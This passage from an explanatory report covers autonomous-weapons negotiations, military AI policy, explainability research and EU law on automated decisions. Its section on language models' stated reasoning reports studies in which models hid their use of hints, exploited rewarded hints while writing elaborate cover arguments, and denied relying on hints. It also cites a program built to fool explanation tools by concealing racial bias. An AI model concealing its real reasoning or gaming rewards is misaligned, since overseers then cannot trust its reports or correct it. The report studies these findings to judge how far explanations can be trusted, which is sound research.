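An invented example shows what these limits achieve. A drone searches for military vehicles in countryside with two civilian vehicles per square kilometre. Its software mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones, and it attacks everything it matches. Over 50 square kilometres it will see 100 civilian vehicles, so the expected number of mistaken matches is one:

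2 vehicles per km² × 50 km² × 0.01 = 1

Over 5 square kilometres, the system will encounter only 10 civilian vehicles, and the expected number of mistaken matches falls to 0.1, or one in every ten such missions on average.

The length of a mission has a similar effect because vehicles move. If 15 more civilian vehicles drive into the smaller area each hour, a drone that stays for six hours will encounter another 90, bringing the total to 100 and the expected number of mistakes back to one. A commander who limits the area but not the duration may barely reduce the expected number of mistakes.

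Dividing up a search makes it safer only if people review the plan before each flight. An army that sent ten drones to search 5 square kilometres each would still expect one mistaken match across all 50 square kilometres. People can reduce that risk by looking at recent images, leaving out the area with a busy market, and stopping the remaining flights if the first drone attacks a tractor.

These calculations assume that the error rate is right. Suppose 40 of the 100 civilian vehicles are old army trucks that farmers have bought, and the software matches all of them. A drone with enough missiles could then attack 40 farmers. If the commander has capped the mission at two engagements, the drone can attack at most two vehicles before a person has to authorise more. The cap holds whether the software's error rate is 1 per cent or 40 per cent, and however many vehicles are on the road.

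A cap limits the number of mistakes but does little to prevent the first one. At the original error rate, the chance of at least one mistaken match among 100 civilian vehicles is about 63 per cent, if the errors are independent. A single missile can also kill everyone on a bus. The cap has to cover the whole operation. Each Harpy munition can attack only once, because it destroys itself when it attacks, but an army that launches 100 could still make 100 mistaken attacks.

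In the final week of the 2026 talks, the chair proposed wording that kept the references to target types, duration and area but left out the number of engagements. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for that number to be restored. Norway accepted that the broader term "scale of operation" already covered it, but argued that requiring fresh authorisation after a set number of engagements was a very practical way to keep a weapon in line with its commander's intentions. On the arithmetic, Norway is right about weapons that search for targets. But a cap of two could be fatal for a ship under attack from a dozen missiles, so a cap for defensive guns would have to be much higher or apply only to certain targets.

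### Whether people must be able to intervene

Shortly before the GGE adopted its report, Türkiye stated for the record that the report's references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control over a weapon at every phase of its use.

The first part of that reading had wide support. The ICRC told the talks that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Ireland, which wanted stronger wording than the chair had proposed, also accepted that control need not be constant or direct. The main disagreement was over what people must still be able to do after launch. Ireland's proposal would have required them to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation.

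Singapore objected that this was impossible for air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. Norway replied that the proposal did not require constant control, but that people had to be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon whenever the law called for one. Pakistan distinguished care from capacity, arguing that if the rule required only care, a commander who had been diligent before launch would satisfy it, whatever the weapon then did. Israel preferred to focus on whether the weapon's use complied with the law, and said people could exercise judgement through its design, settings and the decision to activate it.

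Singapore's example is convincing for a gun that fires for half a minute, but much less so for a drone that searches for six hours, because civilians may arrive or soldiers may surrender long after launch. The duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful is of little use if nobody can reach the weapon. A radio link would help, but the enemy can jam it or use it to locate the operators. An army that cannot rely on a link can shorten the mission instead, so that less can change during it. A weapon that operators cannot recall therefore needs a much tighter time limit than one they can.

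### The Red Cross's stricter limits

The ICRC wants some uses of autonomous weapons banned, however carefully a commander limits where and when they occur. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the ICRC again urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. It first proposed these rules in 2021.

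A weapon is unpredictable in this sense if its users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story, contrasts such weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable. The December draft already contained much of this first ban. It prohibited using autonomous weapons whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law requires.

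The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on targeting people that would go further than the drafts. It would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines defines them in nearly the same words. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also feared that police forces would adopt them, and that armed groups and criminals would acquire or modify them.

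The first of these reasons is a prediction about performance, and Arkin's supporters could answer it if software became able to recognise surrender reliably. Better software would not answer the other reasons and might strengthen them, since the ability to pick out particular people would make a cheap weapon more useful to a death squad.

For the remaining weapons, the ICRC wanted to allow attacks only on military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. A tank remains a military objective even when it is parked. The law also lets armies attack objects that become military through their use, their intended purpose or their location. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to ordinary service. The bus is a lawful target only while it serves the military, but a weapon launched during that time might strike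 it afterwards.

In the earlier calculation, if limiting the search to tanks reduced the false-match rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the expected number of mistakes over 50 square kilometres would fall from one to 0.1, the same reduction as shrinking the area to 5 square kilometres. The ICRC regarded paragraph 7E of the December draft as a limit of this kind, but the group had removed it by July 2026.

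The restriction would also make it harder for armies to fight the many armed groups that use ordinary pickup trucks. These trucks are military targets only because of how they are used, so an army could not use autonomous weapons against them. Armies with tanks would then have a reason to switch to pickups, which would put civilian drivers at greater risk from every kind of weapon.

Even this scheme does not fully apply the rule that machines should not make life-and-death decisions, although the ICRC used much the same words in its November statement. An autonomous weapon could still select a tank and kill its crew. If the objection is that a machine reduces a person to a data point, the crew have at least as good a complaint as an infantryman, since the weapon does not register them at all. The ICRC's distinction makes more sense as a way to prevent mistakes and misuse, because software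 can recognise a tank more reliably than it can judge whether a person is still fighting.

### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The United States has relied on a domestic policy instead. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous weapons to let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version was still current in spring 2026. In a 2018 paper, the US government explained that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible, since the judgement required could vary between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. People must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but they don't have to approve each target.

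Some of the directive's requirements resemble the GGE's measures. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match its commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or request further input from an operator. The Pentagon must test the weapon against enemies who adapt, and retest it if machine learning or another change alters how it operates.

Senior Pentagon officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and once before the armed forces receive them. The rule exempts human-supervised systems, such as Phalanx, that defend crewed ships and bases from sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, though a recent defence law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

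This review can stop a badly designed weapon before it reaches a battlefield, which no limit on a single mission can do. But the officials assess a type of weapon, often years before anyone knows where commanders will use it. A drone that performs well in open desert could pass the review and later fly over a town. Protection there depends on the commander, and the directive sets no maximum area, duration or number of attacks. The directive would also allow the "completely autonomous systems" envisaged in the April 2026 targeting doctrine, if they met its standards and the officials approved them. Its main difference from the ICRC's scheme is that it bans no category of target, not even people.

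### From control to command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that the word "control" is a problem because it implies machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They expect the human role to move from controlling robots to commanding them.

Hepworth and colleagues take mission command as their model. It began in the Prussian army, and NATO and many Western armies now say they follow it. The commander explains the purpose of an operation, sets the constraints and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to work out how to achieve it. A lieutenant who finds a bridge destroyed can look for another crossing without asking, because he knows why his general wanted him across the river. They do not assume that machines can fully take the lieutenant's place. In their comparison with the principles of mission command, they answer "Yes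 and No" for several.

The proposal is a more accurate description of how armies are likely to use capable machines than the image of an operator with a joystick. But its criticism does not apply to every account of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven did not require micromanagement, and most of the measures in the GGE's draft are constraints that a commander sets in advance.

Mission command also depends on qualities in the subordinate that a machine lacks. The lieutenant has his own legal duties, must refuse a clearly unlawful order and can go to prison if he commits a crime. He can also recognise when changed circumstances mean an order no longer makes sense. The GGE's December draft stated that the law of war imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, not on machines. An army that gives a machine an intention to interpret, as it would a lieutenant, therefore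 loses one of the checks on its conduct and needs firmer limits on area, time and targets to compensate.

### Nuclear weapons

Several governments have promised never to let a machine decide to use nuclear weapons, whatever limits are set on it. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement.

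The decision to use nuclear weapons is the clearest case of one that should be reserved for humans, partly because a country would face it rarely, if ever, and so does not need to process thousands of targets a day. The first mistake could kill millions of people, and no cap on the number of engagements would make that tolerable. In 1983 Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged that a real attack would involve far more missiles and correctly reported a false alarm. A system that passed on every warning above a set level of confidence might have reported a real attack.

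The military argument for automation is that a surprise attack could kill a country's leaders before they gave an order. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure that it could retaliate even then, but by most accounts the final launch still depended on officers in a bunker.

The pledges allow more use of AI than they may seem to. The American, British and French wording covers actions that inform a decision, while the statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself. Software could assess radar signals, estimate the chance of an attack and recommend a response without breaking the Biden-Xi statement. A president with ten minutes to decide has little chance to check such an assessment independently. A draft resolution that the United Nations listed in 2025 addressed the possible risks of integrating AI into the command, control and communications systems of nuclear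 weapons. The pledges are also political promises without inspections, and no government is likely to let a rival examine the software that would warn it of an attack.

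## What an explanation of a machine's decision can show

A president with ten minutes to respond to a computer's warning of nuclear attack would want to know why the computer gave it, and an analyst looking at a proposed target would want to know why it was proposed. The 2019 panel began its recommendation by saying that people should be able to explain the decisions of autonomous systems. Engineers can produce several kinds of explanation, but even a clear and convincing one may be wrong about how the system reached its output. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output.

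### Who needs the explanation

In the earlier example of a drone that mistook an ambulance for a military truck, the people involved needed different explanations. The table shows what would help each of them.

| Person | What would help |
|---|---|
| Operator, before the strike | Evidence she can check in seconds, such as the part of the image that most affected the match |
| Investigator, afterwards | The original images and software, so that he can change one thing at a time and run the program again |
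| Victim's family | A plain account of what the people and the software did |
| Engineer | Patterns across thousands of cases, and measurements from inside the program |

The operator has the hardest task because she is the only one who doesn't yet know that anything is wrong. The family would need more than a perfect account of the recognition software, because that would not explain why a commander sent the drone to search near a hospital.

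### Models that people can read

The most direct approach is to use a model so simple that people can follow all of its workings. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gave an example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Her model predicts that the police will arrest a defendant again within two years if at least one of these conditions holds:

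- The defendant is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences.
- The defendant has more than three previous offences.

The rules predict no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reported that they were about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida, as COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula, used in American courts. A defendant can apply the rules by hand and correct a wrong age or offence count. He can also object to the rules themselves, for instance because they treat young men more harshly than young women.

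Rudin argued against keeping a complex model and building a simpler one to explain it, which is the usual alternative to using a readable model. If the simple model always agreed with the complex one, the complex one would be unnecessary. If they agreed in 90 per cent of cases, the simple model's explanations would be wrong in the other 10 per cent, and a defendant could not tell whether his case was among them. She also denied that readable models are usually less accurate, at least for data with meaningful categories such as age and previous offences.

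Reading a model can reveal errors that an accuracy test would miss. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues described an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One program learned the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk. The records did show this pattern, because hospitals had sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment had saved many of them. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the intensive care that had lowered their risk. The researchers decided not to use the project's most accurate model, a neural network, on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, or others like it, and they could not read it to find out.

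This approach is harder to use on images from a drone's camera. An image consists of millions of numbers, and no short list of rules about single pixels will identify a truck. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with parts of stored examples, so a user can see which examples the program matched to the picture. These classifiers are easier to inspect than an ordinary neural network, but the user still has to judge why the program treats two patches as alike.

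### Dividing up a score

When a model is too complex to read, engineers often use feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a share of the credit for the output. The best-known method uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted it to machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

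Suppose a program scores vehicles from 0 to 100 according to how military they appear. Feature A is a gun-shaped object on the roof, and feature B is a place in a convoy. A vehicle scores 20 with neither feature, 50 with A alone, 30 with B alone and 80 with both. Shapley's formula for the contribution of feature *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of features, *S* is a set of features that does not include *i*, and |S| is the number of features in that set. v(S) is the score with only those features present, so the last bracket is the change in the score when *i* is added to them. The sum covers every possible *S*. The fraction with factorials is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The formula therefore adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages the change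 in the score when *i* is added.

With two features there are only two orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 50 − 20 = 30 | 80 − 50 = 30 |
| B, then A | 80 − 30 = 50 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| Average | 40 | 20 |

A therefore contributes 40 and B contributes 20. Together they account for the whole rise from 20 to 80.

These Shapley values do not show how the features work together. In this program, the roof object counts for more when the vehicle is in a convoy. Another program might give 20 with neither feature, 60 with A alone, 40 with B alone and 80 with both. In that program, A always adds 40 and B always adds 20, so its Shapley values are the same as this program's.

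The programs could still make different decisions. Suppose a drone attacks any vehicle that scores at least 55. If a vehicle with the roof object leaves the convoy, the original program lowers the vehicle's score to 50 and the drone holds fire, while the other program gives it 60 and the drone attacks. An operator who saw only "A: 40, B: 20" could not tell whether the drone would attack.

The calculation also depends on how the software handles an absent feature. Most programs cannot process a picture with a hole in it, so the software fills the gap, perhaps with an average value or part of another picture, and the choice of filler can change the calculated contributions. Each extra feature doubles the number of possible sets. Thirty features form more than a billion sets, so the software usually estimates the contributions or uses shortcuts that suit particular kinds of model.

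A developer can exploit the artificial records that attribution methods create to explain a program's decisions. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built a program that judged real defendants by their race but switched to a harmless rule when it detected these records. Many of the resulting explanations attributed its decisions to an irrelevant feature instead of race.

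Even a correct attribution describes the program, not the vehicle. The formula gives the gun-shaped object on the roof 40 points even if it is a ladder. The attribution helps the operator only if it leads her to look at the roof.

### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different result. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell gave the example of a loan applicant who earns £30,000 and learns that the bank would have approved his loan if he had earned £45,000. To find such an explanation, a computer tries altered versions of the application and, from those the model approves, picks the one that differs least from the original.

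This kind of explanation suits the affected person better than a list of contributions does. The applicant can check whether the bank had his income right and has some idea of what to change before he applies again. The bank can also give him the explanation without revealing its model.

But a decision usually has many true counterfactuals. In the original vehicle example, with an attack threshold of 55, the drone would have held fire if the roof object had been absent (a score of 30) or if the vehicle had been outside the convoy (a score of 50). An army under criticism could cite whichever counterfactual was more convenient. Finding the smallest change also requires judgement, because there is no obvious way to compare £15,000 of extra income with two more years in the same job.

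Counterfactuals are most useful to an investigator, who can test many of them. After a strike on an ambulance, she could enlarge the red cross in the recorded image, move the vehicle out of the convoy or remove the object from its roof, and rerun the program after each change. This would show which changes would have prevented the match, but not whether the commander should have used that program near a hospital.

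### Heat maps and what the network has learned

For images, attribution usually produces a saliency map, in which bright colours mark the pixels that supposedly mattered most. The maps are often easy to interpret, since a program that has labelled a picture "truck" may produce a map of a glowing truck. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned.

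Researchers tested several methods for mapping which parts of an image influence a network's output. In one test, they replaced a trained network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. In another, they trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels, so there was no real connection between pictures and labels to learn. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change greatly in these tests. Maps from some methods did, including a simple one that measures how much a small change in each pixel affects the output. Maps from two others, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, barely changed.

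The maps from those two methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a basic program that traces outlines in an image without using the network. An operator might take a neat outline of a truck as a sign that the software had recognised the truck, although a network filled with random numbers could have produced a similar picture. Engineers have developed many other methods since 2018, but a map that passes these tests could still mislead, because passing shows only that the map depends on the model.

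A faithful map also shows only which parts of an image the program used, not how it used them. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky, the maps of the evidence for "husky" and for "flute" looked much the same, since both highlighted the dog's face.

### A language model's stated reasoning

Many current language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read this reasoning, but it may not describe the calculations that produced the answer, because training teaches a model to write text that leads to good answers.

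*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives a simple example, which Anthropic's researchers found by tracing the calculations inside one of their models. To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of internal features to estimate the answer and another to work out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but not the one it had used.

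Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured the problem more systematically in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were harmless, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer, while others suggested that the model had obtained the answer improperly. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, this happened 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

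They also trained a model in artificial settings that rewarded it for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. It learned to choose those answers almost every time, but in most of the settings it mentioned the hints in less than 2 per cent of cases. Instead, it often wrote an elaborate argument for the wrong answer.

The hints in the main experiment were easy to use, so the models did not need to reason about them in writing. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used hints that were too complex for models to exploit without working through them in text. The written reasoning then almost always revealed that a model had used the hint. Reading a model's reasoning therefore seems to be a better way to detect a complicated plan than a simple bias, such as a tendency to mark men of a certain age as militants.

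William Walden's *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026) extended the Anthropic experiment by asking models directly about unusual content in the question. Models denied relying on hints that had demonstrably influenced their answers, even when their instructions allowed them to use hints. These false denials do not show that the models had an accurate record of their own workings and chose to hide it.

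These findings matter for the war on Iran, in which Claude reportedly drafted legal justifications for strikes. A military lawyer can check the facts and the law in such a justification, and it may be a sound argument for the attack. But it is not reliable evidence of why the software ranked that target above others.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Even a faithful explanation improves a decision only if the person reading it can use it to tell good advice from bad. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), with people who judged the tone of reviews or answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI. People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

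In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American doctors and other clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. They deliberately biased some of the AI models, for example to overdiagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw a heat map of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the AI.

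| Help given to clinicians | Change in diagnostic accuracy, from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard AI with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps should have exposed the biased models, because they often highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis. But the heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference that could be due to chance. Two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, so training might have helped. Still, these were trained professionals who could study each case without being under fire.

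Readable models do not automatically solve this problem. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a model. People who could see a simple model's formula were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted them. Rudin's case for readable models is therefore stronger for experts who examine a model before anyone uses it than for an operator who sees one case at a time.

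Explanations seem to help more when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people mazes and exits suggested by an AI. In difficult mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when an explanation marked the route, because following a marked route is much easier than solving the maze. In easy mazes, the explanation made little difference.

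A targeting display could apply the same idea by showing the reviewer where each claim came from and how old it is. At Minab, a line stating when someone had last confirmed that the building was military might have prompted a reviewer to look for a newer source, while a heat map of the roof probably would not have.

### Reliability and reasons

If explanations are often unfaithful and people struggle to use them, it may be better to demand proof that a system works than to demand explanations. The philosopher Alex John London made this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century and lithium for mood disorders for decades without anyone knowing how either drug worked. Careful trials can show that a treatment helps even when the theory behind it is incomplete or wrong. London wanted the same kind of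 evidence for each use of medical software.

The comparison works for many machines. A patient with an implanted defibrillator has more reason to care about its track record than about getting an explanation for each shock. Requiring explanations could also lead to deaths if the most accurate program were the hardest to explain.

The usual reply is that people cannot take responsibility for a decision without reasons. A doctor who prescribes lithium has reasons, even if she cannot explain its chemistry. She can describe the diagnosis, the trial results, the side effects and the alternatives she rejected. A commander could justify sending a weapon after tanks in much the same way, by citing its test results and the limits he placed on the mission. To take responsibility, he would have to explain why he relied on the machine, but he may not need to know how it works.

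The reply is stronger when a decision depends on what a particular person has done. Suppose software marks a man as a militant and is right about 95 per cent of the people it marks. The figure supports a prediction about him, but it does not show what he did to lose his protection as a civilian, and he cannot dispute it by showing that a claim about his conduct is false. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people need explanations of the rules that govern them so that they can look after their interests and challenge mistakes. Her argument concerns institutions such as employers and credit agencies, but someone on a target list has even more at stake and usually no chance to object.

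London's approach also depends on good trials. The pneumonia rule about asthma would have passed a test on past patients but failed once a hospital acted on it. No government has published comparable trial evidence for autonomous weapons under realistic combat conditions, so armies that refuse to explain their systems cannot yet cite a public record of reliability instead.

### The dispute in Geneva

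In 2026, participants in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons considered recommending both reliability and explanation. Subparagraph 39(c) of the draft report, which UNODA (2026) lists as circulated on 7 July, covered predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The chair's suggested revision in August renumbered the subparagraph 40(c), removed the word "adequately" and called for the weapons' effects to be predictable as well as their functioning.

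France, Australia, Singapore and Japan wanted to restore "adequately" or a similar word. According to a United Nations transcript of the morning session on 2 September, France argued that complete explainability might be neither possible nor necessary for weapons that use machine learning. Türkiye said that nobody could guarantee absolute predictability for a system that learns. Norway thought that a reasonable reader would not take the wording to require certainty, but it was willing to consider a qualifier.

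China asked the group to delete "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable", leaving only the demand for reliability. It argued that international rules should respect countries' different circumstances and military needs and avoid intruding on their domestic affairs. Israel also wanted to remove "explainable" and "traceable" but accepted "sufficiently predictable and reliable". India was prepared to work on predictability and reliability but had reservations about explainability and traceability, which it said did not come from the law of war and had no common interpretation. Russia said it could not accept the terms unless the group defined them. The United States proposed replacement wording that mentioned only reliability.

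According to a United Nations record of the afternoon session, the United Kingdom agreed that the terms had no distinct legal meanings but wanted to keep explainability. It pointed out that engineers normally use "traceable" to mean that someone can reconstruct the data and logic behind an output, not that someone can trace a weapon's action to an accountable person. The British delegate thought the text would be clearer with explainability alone, and wanted systems to be explainable to the people who decide on their development and use, which would include the engineer and the commander but not the victim's family.

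Pakistan gave the fullest defence of the original wording. It argued that commanders need predictability to anticipate what a weapon will do, and reliability to know it will do so consistently. It said investigators need traceability and explainability afterwards to establish who was responsible. Italy added that explanations help developers and users find and reduce bias.

The complaint about definitions was reasonable, but the group had a way to resolve it. On 3 September a delegate from Nottingham University offered a one-sentence definition of each term, but no government took them up in that session. The claim that the terms lie outside the law of war is weakest for predictability because, as a delegate from Utrecht University pointed out, an attacker cannot take precautions or judge whether civilian harm would be excessive without some ability to foresee an attack's effects. The claim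 is stronger for explainability, because a commander may be able to foresee those effects from test results alone.

China's argument about domestic affairs is harder to assess, because the subparagraph was only a recommendation and did not mention foreign inspectors. Some governments may have feared that explanations would lead to disclosure. Before the group adopted the report, Türkiye said for the record that nobody should read it as requiring states to share source code or training data, according to a UN transcript.

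The chair's revised draft of 3 September dropped explainability from subparagraph 39(c) but kept the other three terms. According to a United Nations transcript, he acknowledged when presenting it that some delegations saw no shared interpretation of the terms, while many others considered them very important. That afternoon, the United States said it would prefer to delete the whole subparagraph but was still willing to work on the concepts, and Israel supported deletion. Pakistan, Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru objected, according to the United Nations record of the session. Peru said it would want explainability restored if the group reopened the question of deletions.

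The parties finished the report in a private session that ran from the evening of 4 September into the early hours of the next day. The version they adopted contained none of the four terms. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. In the public sessions, China asked to remove three of the terms, and the United States and Israel favoured removing the whole subparagraph. Those sessions do not show who insisted on removal at the end or what other states received in return. Ireland had wanted the terms to stay so that later negotiators could develop them, but those negotiators will now have to propose them again.

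## Human review and explanation in civilian law

Negotiators in Geneva dropped explainability from their report on autonomous weapons, but companies in the European Union must already explain some automated decisions. If a phone company rejects someone because of a computer's credit check, that person can demand reasons, ask a human to reconsider and go to court. Such rights cover decisions about credit, jobs and benefits. They are an example of the panel's principles as enforceable duties, but their effect depends heavily on the people who have to use them.

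### Decisions based "solely" on software

The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. A French law of 1978 had already stopped courts from relying solely on automated processing to assess someone's behaviour (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

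Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a human signature were enough to take a decision outside the article, a company could avoid the rule by paying somebody to sign. The EU's data protection authorities therefore said, in guidelines first adopted in 2017, that a token review does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

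It can be hard to tell a real review from a token one. From 2014, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but they did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish campaign group. That figure alone does not prove they failed to check. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its constitutional court ruled that the government should have set the rules for it in a statute.

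In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court examined Uber's claim that its employees had reviewed the cases of several drivers it had dismissed for suspected fraud. The court was not persuaded that the employees' involvement had been much more than symbolic, and it treated the dismissals as automated.

Article 22 allows solely automated decisions in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
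- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply if the software uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Under these exceptions, Article 22 often allows software to decide first, with a human involved only if someone objects.

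### When a credit score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, dealt with decisions split between two companies. SCHUFA is a private German credit agency that predicts how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court called OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her her data and erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but said that the individual factors and their weights were trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

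If SCHUFA was right, OQ could not get a full explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the lender's decision, and the lender could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody has invoked the right. National laws that authorise automated decisions must also guarantee human intervention and the chance to contest the result.

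Under this approach, whether the rule applies depends on what determines the outcome, not who signs the refusal. If a bank clerk follows nearly every score, the rule now covers the credit agency, even though the clerk makes the final decision. But the court did not say how strongly a lender has to rely on a score for the rule to apply. A bank that also weighs an applicant's income and its own records could argue that the score was only one factor among several.

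OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018, and more than five years later she still had no final answer. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court had yet to decide whether the score had played a determining role and, if so, whether an exception permitted it.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what a company must tell someone in OQ's position. A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. Yet the score it showed her indicated very good credit, so it seems to have explained a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

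Article 15 of the GDPR gives people access to their own data and, when a decision is automated, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court read this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". It also indicated which kinds of explanation would be enough.

| What the company offers | Does it satisfy Article 15? |
|---|---|
| A complex formula or algorithm | No, because it is not concise and intelligible |
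| A detailed description of every step | No, for the same reason |
| A clear account of which personal data it used and how they led to the result | Yes, if it describes the real procedure |
| How far different data would have changed the result | A national court may find this sufficient for a credit profile |

The last kind is a counterfactual explanation, so a company could still choose whichever true one suits it best.

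The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, but customers may struggle to check it. CK could tell that something was wrong because the two results contradicted each other. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought a proper check would require the formula, CK's value for each factor, and scores the agency had produced with the same method in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not give customers a general right to all of this information.

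The ruling does, however, require a company that claims a trade secret to show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever trade secrets were at stake. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

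### The fine against Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million, the second-largest penalty under the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or poor customer ratings. Drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. According to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), Uber did not tell drivers that software had made these decisions, so they could not properly contest them.

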